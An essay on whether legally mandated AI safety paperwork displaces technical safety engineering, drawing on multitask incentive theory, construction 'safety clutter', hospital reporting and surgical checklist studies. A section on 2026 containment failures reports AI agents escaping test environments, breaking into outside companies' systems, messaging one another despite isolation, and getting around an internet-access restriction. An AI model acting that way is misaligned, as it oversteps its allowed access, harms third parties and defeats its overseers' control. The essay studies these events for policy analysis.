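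When the pressure comes from people whose beliefs differ from the company's, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, the company tries to satisfy them at the lowest cost to itself, and whether it adopts a measure depends less on how well the measure works. Redwood Research expects safety laws to cause this problem, because legislators have to choose precautions in advance, prefer those that outsiders can verify, and face lobbying over the wording. A law that capped the risk itself would let developers find the cheapest way to comply, but Redwood doubts that regulators would get accurate risk assessments.

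This failure weakens the argument that a bad requirement uses up goodwill. If the company in the example adopted the paperwork only to satisfy a regulator, it might not bring back the isolated test environments after the law was repealed, and could just work 2% faster instead. Such a requirement can still displace safety work by taking up specialists' time, but its critics can't assume that the company would have given up as much for something better.

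Redwood's model also gives a reason to be careful about taking compute from capability research. A developer in a stronger position can give up more for safety, so slowing it down could shrink its later safety budget. Redwood thinks this effect is weaker than it first appears, because advances spread between companies through products, new hires and conversation.

### What has happened to safety budgets

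OpenAI's experience suggests that safety research can lose resources even without a legal requirement. In July 2023 the company pledged to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then for research on keeping superintelligent AI under human control, over the next four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team doing this research never received that much compute and that the company repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team that month after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute.

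No American state had a frontier safety law at the time, so complying with one can't have diverted the chips. The episode is a reason to doubt that resources freed from compliance would automatically go to safety research. It is weaker evidence on whether a law would have helped, because nobody could enforce the pledge.

The pledge was also less generous than it sounds, because OpenAI based it on the compute it had in 2023. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20% of its current compute will equal only 1.25% of its compute four years later.

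Some of Anthropic's experience points the other way. According to Karnofsky, its old safety policy helped it build up security staff and systems faster. In its filing, the company says it has delayed releases and limited models' initial availability so that safety measures could keep up. It also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). In these cases the burden fell at least partly on the company's products and capability research, as it would with a fixed total budget. But these were largely the company's own decisions, and the delays don't show how much additional safety work it did in the meantime.

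A share prospectus isn't a neutral source either. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down how much it was willing to give up for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company to investors.

These examples don't show whether a legal requirement increases safety budgets. A direct test would compare a company's safety spending before and after a law took effect, or compare companies just above and just below the law's size threshold. California's law took effect only in January 2026, and the 6% estimate for Anthropic covers a single week more than six months later. Without a comparable figure from 2025, outsiders can't tell whether the company's safety share has risen or fallen.

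### How much developers spend on safety

That 6% is still one of the few figures on safety spending that a frontier developer has published. Anthropic released it in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of the share of its research that AI performs and how well staff oversee its AI agents. The estimate covers July 13 to 20 and relies on best-effort labels for what each job was doing.

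Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic considers the estimate conservative and compute an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research depends more on people. The article also gives a figure of 12%, which EconoTimes describes as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research of all kinds, not just safety research.

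The 6% is also a share of research compute, not all compute. If research took about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute, safety received about 4% of the total, close to the 5% that Gan assumes. At the spending rate of early 2026, 4% would be about $360 million over six months. This estimate is rough because it applies one week's percentage to half a year's spending and counts the company's internal use as research.

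Including spending on people could considerably change the estimate of safety's share. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). More than 40% of its spending therefore went to other things, including salaries, and the 6% doesn't measure how much of that was for safety. The staff count of 3.4% across four labs leaves out compute, so the two percentages can't be added or compared directly.

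Outside estimates have other gaps. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models), but doesn't separate safety from other research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 blog post, compares the companies by their publications. As a commenter on its LessWrong copy objected, frontier labs rarely publish research that would help others build stronger models, but many publish safety work. Counting papers would therefore tend to make safety look like a larger part of their research than it is.

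Better figures would matter if legislators tried to protect safety research directly. The AI Futures Project has proposed a minimum share of compute for safety research, and a group of researchers including Yoshua Bengio called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no such minimum. Legislators who set one would have to decide whether required tests count towards it. If the tests count, a developer could move compute from safety research to testing and still meet the minimum, because its reported safety share would stay the same.

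## Why might visible procedures replace harder technical work?

If required tests count towards a minimum for safety spending, a developer has a reason to run more of them even when its own researchers think other work would reduce risk more. A regulator can see that a test took place, but research on controlling AI agents may produce no visible results for a year, and if it succeeds, the regulator can't observe the accidents it prevented.

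*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how people divide their effort when only some of their tasks are easy to measure and reward. One example is paying teachers according to students' scores on tests of basic skills. Teachers may work harder, as supporters of such pay expect, but they may also spend less time on creative thinking and students' writing, which the tests don't measure. A few may cheat. In 1989, a South Carolina teacher gave her geography students answers to a statewide test because their scores affected her performance rating.

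A safety team at an AI developer faces a similar choice. Let m be documented work, such as risk reports and sign-offs, and let t be technical work, such as isolating test environments or looking for ways around the company's own monitoring. The rewards for the two tasks are w_m and w_t. A reward here is anything that makes the team want to do more of a task, including promotion, the avoidance of a fine and the satisfaction of solving a problem. Suppose the effort costs the team

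cost = ½(m² + t² + 2gmt)

This is a simple case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The squared terms make each extra hour on a task harder than the last. The number g, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks affect each other. Doing more of one task makes the other harder if g is positive and easier if g is negative.

The team adds to each task until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, so w_m = m + gt and w_t = t + gm. Solving for technical work gives

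t = (w_t − g·w_m)/(1 − g²)

Now suppose a new law raises the reward for documented work from 1 to 1.5, while the reward for technical work stays at 1:

| How the tasks affect each other | Documented work, before → after | Technical work, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (g = 0.5) | 0.67 → 1.33 | 0.67 → 0.33 |
| They are independent (g = 0) | 1.00 → 1.50 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| They help each other (g = −0.25) | 1.33 → 1.87 | 1.33 → 1.47 |

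When the tasks compete, technical work falls by half, even though nobody cut its budget or told anyone to neglect it. The team's total effort rises by 25%, so a manager who counts only hours spent on safety would think safety work had increased. If the reward for documents reached 2, technical work would stop.

In this model, each extra unit of documented work removes g units of technical work. A requirement therefore improves safety only if a unit of documented work reduces risk more than the g units of technical work it removes. If g is 0.5, documented work that is half as useful as technical work leaves safety unchanged. If g is negative, even a useless document improves safety a little, because the team does more technical work while producing it.

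### When documents and engineering compete

The shortage of specialists is the main reason to expect a positive g, since the person who can explain a safeguard is often the person who would improve it. Timing can make the competition for specialists worse, because the engineers who understand an incident may still be trying to stop it during New York's 72-hour window for reporting it. Interruptions also take more time than the reporting itself, because an engineer who stops halfway through rebuilding a test environment has to work out where she was when she returns.

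Reporting requirements can prompt technical work when a report needs a fact that nobody has yet. If a developer must state whether its monitoring would catch an agent that copies files out of a test, and nobody has checked, someone has to run the experiment. Logs that a company starts keeping for incident reports may also help it notice the next incident sooner.

The g of a single duty could be negative at first and positive later. For example, a team's first risk report may turn up several unanswered questions, while its fourth in a year may mostly repeat the third with new dates. If lawyers can write a document without help from engineers, g is close to zero. Nobody appears to have measured g at an AI developer, so the values in the table are illustrative.

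### How much to reward the visible task

Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that the reward for a measurable task should often be weak, or even zero, if people must also do important work that nobody can measure. They used this to explain why home remodeling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and the bonus would be easy to write in. A builder who earned more for speed would take less care, and the homeowner might not notice until later. Commercial builders sign such clauses more often because their clients can specify and check quality.

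Their reasoning also gives a formula for the best reward in the example. Let B_m and B_t be the true values of a unit of documented work and a unit of technical work. The best reward for documents is then

w_m = B_m − g(B_t − w_t)

Suppose documents are worth 1 and technical work 1.5, but the company rewards technical work at only 1. If the tasks compete, with g = 0.5, the best reward for documents is 0.75, less than their worth. If the tasks help each other, with g = −0.25, the best reward is 1.125, more than their worth, because encouraging documents also increases technical work.

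If the company rewards technical work at its full value, the term in brackets is zero, and it should also reward documents at their full value, whatever g is. The harm in the example therefore comes from combining strong rewards for documents with weak rewards for engineering. A company could leave the reward for documents at 1.5 and raise the reward for technical work from 1 to 1.25, which would bring technical work back to 0.67. It might do this by paying staff for every hole they find in a test environment, or by hiring outsiders to try to break out of one and publishing the results.

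Another remedy is to split the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that strong rewards for the measured tasks don't draw effort away from the others. A developer can make a compliance officer responsible for ownership statements and filing deadlines, but a risk assessment is harder to hand over because the officer would have to keep going back to the researchers for answers.

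The model was designed for questions about pay, such as commissions and piece rates, and the evidence cited for it comes from sales forces and fast-food restaurants. It fits that evidence reasonably well, but neither case involves safety. Many safety researchers also care about preventing accidents whether or not anyone rewards them for it. If that motivation doubled w_t to 2, the same new law would still remove 0.33 units of technical work, but the starting level would be 2, so the loss would be 17% instead of 50%.

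### How the list of procedures grows

The model takes the list of duties as given, but in older industries the list has tended to grow. Drew Rae, a safety scientist at Griffith University in Australia, and his colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" in 2018 for the useless part of such lists. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Safety clutter*, a 2026 study of the construction industry, describe the three mechanisms that Rae's group thought produced it:

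- **Duplication** means doing several activities that serve the same purpose. One supervisor told the researchers that his crew heard about the same heat hazard in three meetings on one day, for the same task. An AI developer might describe the same safeguard in a system card, a risk report and a state filing.
- **Generalization** means applying a rule outside the setting that justified it, as when office staff have to follow procedures written for field crews. A lab could do this by making researchers get the approval it designed for tests of autonomous hacking before they give a model a multiple-choice quiz.
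- **Over-specification** means turning a simple precaution into a long procedure. Provan and Rae (2020), in *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, mention a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware store.

Rae's group also argued that adding a safety activity is easier than removing one. Accidents and audits constantly prompt people to add something, while few organizations set aside time to ask what they could stop doing. David Provan, a safety consultant who worked with Rae, gave an example in his talk *Safety clutter and what to do about it* (2020). A company made drivers fill out a form with their route and planned breaks, and still required the form after installing a system that tracked every vehicle in real time. Provan says that people who question such a form risk seeming not to care about safety, and that others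 warn that someone could go to jail if an accident happens after the form is gone.

Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025), in *Decluttering Safety*, heard almost the same story from a construction contractor, so both accounts may come from a single case that has circulated. An employers' representative told them that nobody was reading safety statements that had reached 60 to 90 pages, so companies added a short risk card instead of cutting the statements. Another contractor said that four or five external auditors had reviewed his company's system within 12 months. The auditors disagreed about what the system should contain, and his staff kept rewriting it to satisfy them.

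AI developers could end up in a similar position. California and New York have already set different deadlines for incident reports. If each state also requires its own form, developers could have to write several accounts of a single incident and keep them consistent. Once the Illinois audits begin, an auditor there may disagree with an evaluator in Europe about what makes a good framework. This is a forecast, though, and regulators could prevent most of the duplication by accepting one another's reports.

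Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when it revised its safety policy. This shows that a developer can remove a requirement, but critics regarded the pledge as a real protection. Any attempt to remove clutter will meet similar disagreement about what counts as clutter. Lim and colleagues point out that nobody has tested how safety changes when a construction company removes the practices its staff consider useless, and some of those practices may be protecting people without anyone noticing.

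### Why regulators end up asking for documents

Rae and Provan's *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019) distinguishes safety work, which is what an organization does to manage safety (such as risk assessments, audits and meetings), from the safety of work, which is whether people get hurt. The safety of work is extremely hard to measure, so organizations tend to rely on evidence of safety work instead.

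In their talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae explained why regulators do this too. Workers' safety depends on having suitable tools, a suitable place to work, other people nearby and a sensible way of doing the job. These conditions can change from one day to the next, and an inspector can't be there every day. Even head office has to phone the supervisors of some road crews to find out where the crews are. Regulators therefore check the documents, which are still available when the inspector arrives.

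Inspectors of AI companies would have the same difficulty. A developer may run a huge number of tests on a model, and an engineer can change the settings of a test environment in a minute. An inspector who reads the company's procedure for isolating tests learns what should happen, but not whether a particular test followed the procedure.

Provan describes a mine where workers filled out a risk card before each job. Managers told him the process worked because everyone completed the cards. He and the managers went through a month's worth, about 8,000, and found two that named a hazard. Both came from the same worker, who had reported a broken machine on consecutive days. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the job had to be done, so he did it and ticked the boxes.

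This anecdote comes from a consultant whose firm advises companies on safety, and he may have chosen it because it was extreme. It also doesn't prove the cards were useless, since a worker might look for hazards, fix one and then tick the box. But the managers had been counting completed cards, and that number would have been the same whether the cards prevented many injuries or none.

Pressure to follow procedures can also hide problems from the people who wrote the procedures. Provan described "simulated compliance", in which people work differently when an inspector or safety officer is present. Field workers at one company told him they reported only the incidents they couldn't hide. An AI developer that punished every departure from its framework might similarly hear about fewer departures even though no fewer occurred.

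Rae and Provan argue that even when safety work prevents no injuries, it lets an organization convince others that it is doing enough, which it must do to carry on its main business. They therefore don't conclude that organizations should stop doing safety work. AI developers have a similar need, because governments, customers and the public can't inspect a lab's test environments and often have only published reports to judge by.

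### How far the construction evidence reaches

Raheemy and colleagues held three day-long discussions with 29 construction safety professionals, and one researcher then spent about 200 hours with crews on 11 sites. They concluded that clutter usually comes from how people carry out an activity rather than from the activity itself. For example, a morning safety briefing may be worth having even though a third form recording it is unnecessary. They divided clutter into conditional clutter, which a company could fix by redesigning the activity, and pure clutter, which is based on something false or out of date.

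One participant in a study of construction safety spent more than 90 minutes each morning on overlapping forms before work could start, according to AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds*, a summary of the study for safety professionals. Nobody has reported anything like this at a frontier developer, where a few specialists write long documents several times a year. The harm on building sites comes largely from daily repetition, so it may not carry over to AI unless regulators ask for sign-offs on every test or training run.

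Both construction studies rely on what people in the industry think. Lim and colleagues interviewed 18 people. Construction companies helped fund their work, which is a reason for caution because those companies would save money with fewer forms to fill out. But union representatives and regulators made some of the same complaints, and unions have no obvious interest in weaker safety rules.

Neither study measured whether clutter causes accidents. The AIHS summary first suggests that clutter is a significant reason deaths and serious injuries in construction have stopped falling, but later says that the researchers established no causal link. Raheemy and colleagues say that more evidence is needed. They did find many workers who believed that paperwork was keeping them away from the hazards they were supposed to watch, which is what workers would report if g were positive. Trials and audits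 of mandated procedures in other fields are a stronger test because they don't depend on opinions.

### Pressure on what the documents conclude

Even accurate documents may not be worth the effort, and requiring them can also affect what people write in them. Under Anthropic's old policy, when a finding could have forced a pause, Karnofsky felt pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

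He describes a risk and gives no example of a wrong finding. But his account adds arguing about the answer to documenting and engineering as a third way to spend effort. If a test result is ambiguous and one reading would halt the company's main product, capable people will spend time building the case for the other reading. They may be sincere and even correct, but this work doesn't make the model safer, and it takes up the time of the people who understand the tests best.

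Karnofsky also warns that people who must implement a safeguard they think is unreasonable may work hard to meet its wording and lose sight of its purpose. For example, a developer might promise to run every agent test in an isolated environment, then define "isolated" in a way that its existing setup already satisfies. Because the developer could then truthfully report full compliance, engineers who knew about gaps in the isolation would have less reason to raise them.

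Anthropic's revised policy weakens the link between findings and consequences. A Risk Report has to describe the current level of risk, whatever it is, and Karnofsky expects staff to be more honest when a bad finding doesn't automatically trigger a pause. Weakening that link resembles paying a fixed wage, which Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend when an employer can't measure everything that matters.

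Like a fixed wage, the new policy also means that the writer of a report loses less by doing the job badly. Karnofsky admits that the policy doesn't force anyone to write a good report. He is relying on outsiders to compare different companies' reports, and on staff who care. At a company with few such staff, low stakes might produce an honest report that nobody acts on. A pledge to pause would at least have given managers a reason to fix the problems it described, though they might also have denied those problems to avoid pausing.

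### The containment failures of 2026

In 2026, AI agents at two developers with published safety frameworks got into outside organizations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during tests it had set up incorrectly, dating back to April. Also in July, agents OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into another company's systems. METR, which investigated the OpenAI case, found that agents meant to be isolated had been exchanging messages on a large scale.

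Writing the two frameworks and keeping the agents inside the tests were both safety work. The companies had published frameworks, but their agents still got out of the tests. A published framework therefore did not prove that a developer could contain its own agents.

It is much harder to show that the frameworks contributed to the failures. Evidence that they did might include engineers writing reports when they could have been securing the test environments, managers postponing proposed improvements to isolation to meet a compliance deadline, or managers skipping a check because they had read in a document that someone had already done it. The companies' disclosures, as reported, don't describe anything like this, although a company would have little reason to volunteer it.

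Other explanations are simpler. Developers could have concentrated on other dangers and left both the procedures and the engineering incomplete. Anthropic's old policy, for example, focused mostly on stopping jailbreaks and protecting model weights, neither of which keeps an agent inside a test. The agents were also more capable than earlier ones, so an environment that had been secure enough a year before might no longer have been. Competition could have left too little time for checking, regardless of any paperwork.

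The order of events gives some evidence against displacement. In September, after the first break-ins became public and OpenAI tightened its controls, an agent in one of the company's training runs still got around a restriction on internet access, and OpenAI paused much of the work with its most capable models. OpenAI was almost certainly paying attention to containment by then, so the failure suggests that the engineering is difficult even with that attention. But the same staff had probably spent part of August explaining the July incident to investigators, so this case doesn't rule out displacement.

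We can't tell from the cases whether g is positive or negative. Comparing developers would help, but almost every leading developer has a framework, and a company that discloses less may only appear to have fewer failures.

The model leaves out the danger of the tests themselves. Developers test agents' hacking ability partly because their safety frameworks call for it, and the break-ins happened during tests. If a law requires more such tests without requiring better containment, it gives dangerous agents more opportunities to escape. The benefit B of such a requirement must therefore outweigh both the danger of the tests and the loss of the work they displace.

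The response to these failures could also add clutter. Raheemy and colleagues found that construction companies often answer a serious accident with a blanket rule that also covers work without the same hazard. A lab that required three signatures for every test would slow harmless tests as much as dangerous ones, and engineers would get used to signing them. A rule requiring the lab to try to break out of its own test environment before running a hacking test would apply to far fewer tests and would require the technical work itself.

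### When writing improves the engineering

The same procedure can produce very different work. Provan describes a worker who fills out the whole week's risk cards in advance on a Sunday afternoon, leaving only the date and time blank. Another crew at the same company uses the card to talk through the job and changes its plan, but an audit that counted cards would pass both.

Karnofsky helped write Anthropic's ASL-3 report and credits it with showing staff their weakest defenses. His experience resembles the second crew's. If his account is right, g was negative for that report, and a stronger reward for writing it would also have produced more engineering.

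Karnofsky's account doesn't name a weakness that the report revealed or say whether anyone fixed it, and people who have worked hard on a document tend to think it was worthwhile. The conditions were also favorable. Anthropic had just built the safeguards, the report's writers could question the people who ran them, and the company's board wanted to know whether the safeguards were good enough. A yearly report that follows a state's template and goes to an office with few technical staff might not have the same effect.

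Provan suggests three questions for telling useful safety work from clutter: what an activity is supposed to contribute, how anyone knows that it does, and whether the people involved agree. He once put the third question to a company's safety team of about 150 people, asking them to rate how much some 25 of its safety activities reduced risk. More than half of the activities got a neutral score. A developer could ask the engineers who supply material for its risk reports to rate those reports in the same way. It could also list the changes each report led to, such as a new test or a repaired safeguard. If the list is still empty after several reports, the engineers are probably just completing paperwork.

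## What happened when other fields mandated safety procedures?

Hospitals in the United States report on the quality of their care to government agencies and independent rating organizations. In *The Volume and Cost of Quality Metric Reporting*, Saraswathula and colleagues (2023) estimated how much time and money this reporting took at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. They interviewed the staff involved, calculated the hours spent on reporting, and multiplied those hours by the cost of the staff's time.

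In 2018 the hospital reported 162 measures, most of them related to patient safety. Preparing and reporting the data took 108,478 hours, about the work of 52 full-time employees. It cost $5.0 million in staff time and $0.6 million in fees to outside vendors. These figures exclude any time the hospital spent improving care.

The hospital's total spending was $2.4 billion a year, according to Medical Economics' *Acute care hospitals spend billions on quality data reporting* (2023), so reporting took about 0.2% of its budget. That percentage is a poor measure of how much other work the reports displaced, which depends on whose time they used. An hour of reporting cost about $46 on average, so surgeons probably did little of it. An AI developer's risk report may take far fewer hours, but a larger share of them comes from people who would otherwise be improving the safeguards.

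The cost also depended on where the data came from. A measure that the hospital drew automatically from electronic records cost about $1,900 a year, while one based on insurance claims cost about $37,600. The higher figure surprised the researchers because the hospital already collected claims data for billing. They suspect that details such as which illnesses a patient had on arrival can change a hospital's score without changing the bill, so the hospital pays specialists to get them right. An AI developer that reuses its system card for a state filing might likewise have to pay someone to check the wording, because it now has legal consequences.

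### How much of a doctor's week goes to reporting

*US Physician Practices Spend More Than $15.4 Billion Annually* (Casalino, Gans and colleagues, 2016) reports a national survey of 394 medical practices about the quality measures that insurers and government programs require. Practices spent an average of 15.1 hours per doctor each week on these measures, including 2.6 hours of the doctor's own time, at a yearly cost of $40,069 per doctor.

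Of the 15.1 hours, 12.5 went to entering information into medical records only because the measures required it. The researchers calculated that a doctor could use the 2.6 hours to see about nine more patients a week.

Of the evidence from other fields discussed here, this survey comes closest to showing displacement. But it didn't find that practices saw fewer patients or treated them less safely. Some doctors may have stayed later instead. The hours are also rough, since one person at each practice estimated them for everybody. Practices that disliked the measures may also have been more likely to answer.

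Only 27% of the practices thought the measures represented the quality of care moderately or very well, and only 28% used their scores to decide what to improve. Almost half said that dealing with similar but not identical measures was a significant burden. For example, one Medicare program set its threshold for diabetes control at a blood-sugar reading of 8%, while most health plans used 9%.

Hospital leaders have been more positive. HealthExec's *Hospital execs express concern over ‘clinical meaningfulness’ of quality reporting* describes a survey of 380 hospitals in which 70% agreed that public reporting stimulates work to improve quality. If they are right, reporting crowds in other quality work. But the same leaders doubted that the measures meant much clinically, and the survey recorded their opinions rather than what their staff did.

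### A checklist that seemed to halve deaths

Studies of surgical checklists go further by measuring deaths. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a 19-item checklist for surgical teams to go through aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, checks that any needed antibiotics have been given, and talks through what could go wrong.

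*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

At each hospital, a researcher led the project, management had to support it, and a full-time employee collected data. Before introducing the checklist, the project leaders learned where their own hospital was falling short. Three hospitals also began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays were common.

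The study had no comparison group, so something else could have caused part of the improvement. For example, staff who know they are in a study often work more carefully. At one hospital, teams carried out all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. That fall is hard to explain by the items on the list alone. The checklist may have helped by getting staff to talk to each other, which the researchers couldn't measure, or it may have had nothing to do with the fall.

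### What happened when Ontario required it

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan et al., 2014) compared three-month periods before and after 101 hospitals introduced the checklist, covering more than 200,000 operations. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations once public reporting began.

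This doesn't prove that the checklist had no effect. The data fit anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, but not a halving of deaths. If the checklist did cause the observed fall, it prevented about 64 deaths in three months, which would be an excellent result for a short conversation before each operation.

Supporters of checklists mostly blamed the way Ontario had introduced them. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert, who wrote that the checklist probably failed because "it was not actually used". He argued that if hospitals require a checklist, whoever keeps the records will make sure every box is ticked. Avery Nathens, the chief of surgery at a Toronto hospital, told Healthy Debate (2015) that chiefs of surgery had to go ahead with the checklist whether or not they believed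 in it.

Such surface compliance is plausible, but nobody had watched the operations to see whether teams used the list. Leape also admitted in an interview with AHRQ PSNet that he had "a very strong bias" in favor of checklists and that his first thought had been that something must be wrong with the study. Most of Ontario's hospitals had done more than hand out a form. Of the 101, 97 had run an educational program or something similar, although the province didn't require any team training.

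According to Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change*, Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped create the checklist, suggested that the Ontario study had too few operations, that the operations were too simple, and that three months was too short. The first objection is weak, because Ontario's figures include nearly 1,500 deaths, compared with roughly 90 in the eight-hospital study.

Many of the Ontario operations were minor. But among patients who stayed in the hospital, the risk of death was 1.71% before the checklist, slightly above the starting rate in the eight hospitals, and it fell only to 1.58% afterward. Looking at longer periods didn't change the results much, though habits could still take years to change.

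### Was the checklist unused, or did it never work that well?

Urbach thinks people gave too little thought to a simpler explanation, which is that hospitals had been following many of the checklist's steps for years. He and his colleagues made this point in a reply to critics, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). Accreditors already required staff to mark the site of an operation and verify the patient's identity. A checklist can't add much to precautions that are already routine, so the business-as-usual share may have been large.

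They also argued that earlier studies had exaggerated the benefit. In one Dutch hospital, staff completed the whole checklist for only 39% of operations. Those patients were much less likely to die than patients treated before the checklist was introduced, while patients with partly completed checklists did no better. But staff tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are already in more danger, so the patients with completed checklists were more likely to survive anyway. An AI developer that followed its safety framework closely for minor releases but skipped steps for risky ones could make the framework look protective in the same way.

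In 2019, Urbach and Justin Dimick debated Haynes and Gawande in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* Haynes and Gawande's best evidence came from Scotland, where deaths after surgery fell by 39% during a national safety program that emphasized the checklist. There was no such drop among patients who didn't have surgery, so better hospital care in general is unlikely to explain it.

Scotland also made the checklist mandatory, with better results than Ontario. The support hospitals received may explain the difference. Scotland's program took several years, with a local champion at every hospital and continuous monitoring, according to The Incidental Economist's *When checklists work and when they don't*. However, the program included other measures, so the checklist may explain only part of the improvement.

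In South Carolina, hospitals that completed a voluntary program of coaching and team training had 22% fewer deaths after inpatient surgery. Urbach and Dimick replied that there was no effect across the state as a whole, and that hospitals able to finish such a program differ from those that drop out. Haynes and Gawande agreed that the teams most capable of improving are the most likely to use a checklist well, but said that even those teams need tools.

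The only randomized trial published at the time covered two hospitals and found fewer complications with the checklist but no significant reduction in deaths. Urbach and Dimick criticized the trial for leaving out patients whose teams hadn't followed the checklist, which could bias the result in the same direction as the Dutch study.

The checklist probably doesn't halve deaths in hospitals that already take most of the precautions on it, but it may well prevent some deaths where staff use it seriously. Ontario is therefore an example of an expected benefit that didn't appear. It doesn't show that the checklist displaced other work, because nobody measured what surgical teams stopped doing to make time for it.

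A regulator needs to know why the effect was missing. If Ontario's teams only ticked the boxes, the ministry should have watched more operations or trained more teams. If they used the checklist properly and it added little, more enforcement would have wasted time. A regulator with only compliance rates and death rates can't tell which happened. Neither could a state office that knew only that every AI developer had followed its framework and that accidents hadn't fallen.

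Urbach thinks the checklist helps teams work together and never suggested dropping it, but he worried that hospitals would treat it as the answer to everything. "Now checklists are proliferating and there's a checklist for everything," he told Global News, describing something close to safety clutter.

### Certificates for safety management

AI safety frameworks are more like the management systems that many industrial companies use than like a checklist. OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for such systems, since replaced by ISO 45001. It required companies to identify hazards, set goals, train staff and review their own performance, but it didn't set a maximum injury rate. Outside certifiers checked whether a company's system met the standard, so a company could be certified and still be dangerous.

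*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) used injury records from the Bureau of Labor Statistics to compare certified American workplaces with similar uncertified ones. Workplaces that sought certification were already safer than others. After certification, they had about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses than the comparison would predict.

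This is evidence of a real gain from a largely procedural standard, and it counts against the view that documented systems produce only paperwork. It is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would provide, because a company that seeks certification may be making other safety improvements at the same time, for example if a new plant manager who cares about safety pushes for both.

The companies also chose to be certified, often because customers wanted it. A law requiring every company to adopt the standard would include those less interested in making it work, so the average gain might be smaller. AI developers that wrote safety frameworks before any state required them are more like the companies that chose certification, while a developer that writes its first framework to meet a legal deadline may be more like an Ontario hospital whose chief of surgery didn't believe in the checklist.

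Factory managers also know from long experience what injures people. When they are required to look for hazards, they know to check for unguarded blades and blocked exits. AI developers know less about which of their practices would prevent a serious accident, so a good procedure for finding hazards may still miss the important ones.

### Random inspections in California

The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from California, where the workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in hazardous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces had a 9.4% decline in injury rates and a 26% decline in injury costs.

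Because the agency chose which companies to inspect at random, the inspected companies weren't simply the more careful ones, as South Carolina's volunteers may have been. The cost of injuries also fell more than their number, which suggests that companies weren't just reporting fewer of them after an inspection. Minor injuries are the easiest to hide, and hiding them would have reduced the number of injuries more than their cost.

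The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or put companies out of business, but a study of about 800 workplaces could miss a small effect. Employment is also a poor measure of how much other safety work inspections displace, because a company can keep all its staff while its safety manager spends a month preparing for inspectors instead of fixing machines.

But the study counts injuries of every kind, so its result already reflects that lost month. If preparing for inspectors had caused more accidents elsewhere in the same workplace, those accidents would have reduced the measured benefit. The 9.4% is therefore an estimate of the net effect, pB − V, within the workplace. It doesn't include what the inspectors could have done with their time.

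The same reasoning makes Ontario's result harder to interpret. A checklist that prevented some deaths but distracted nurses from other precautions could produce the same small change as one that did nothing.

A similar trial would be difficult with AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers and catastrophic accidents are much rarer than workplace injuries. Regulators would have to count something more frequent, such as how often a tester can escape an environment that is supposed to be isolated.

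### New York City's bias audits

New York City has mandated audits of AI systems, though to prevent discrimination rather than accidents. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job candidates. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it every year by comparing how often it selects people of different sexes and races. They must also post a summary of the audit online and tell candidates about the software.

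For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only software that substantially replaces or assists human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a posted audit might use no such software, might have concluded that the law doesn't cover its software, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell which explanation applies.

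*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), a later audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city agency in charge relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

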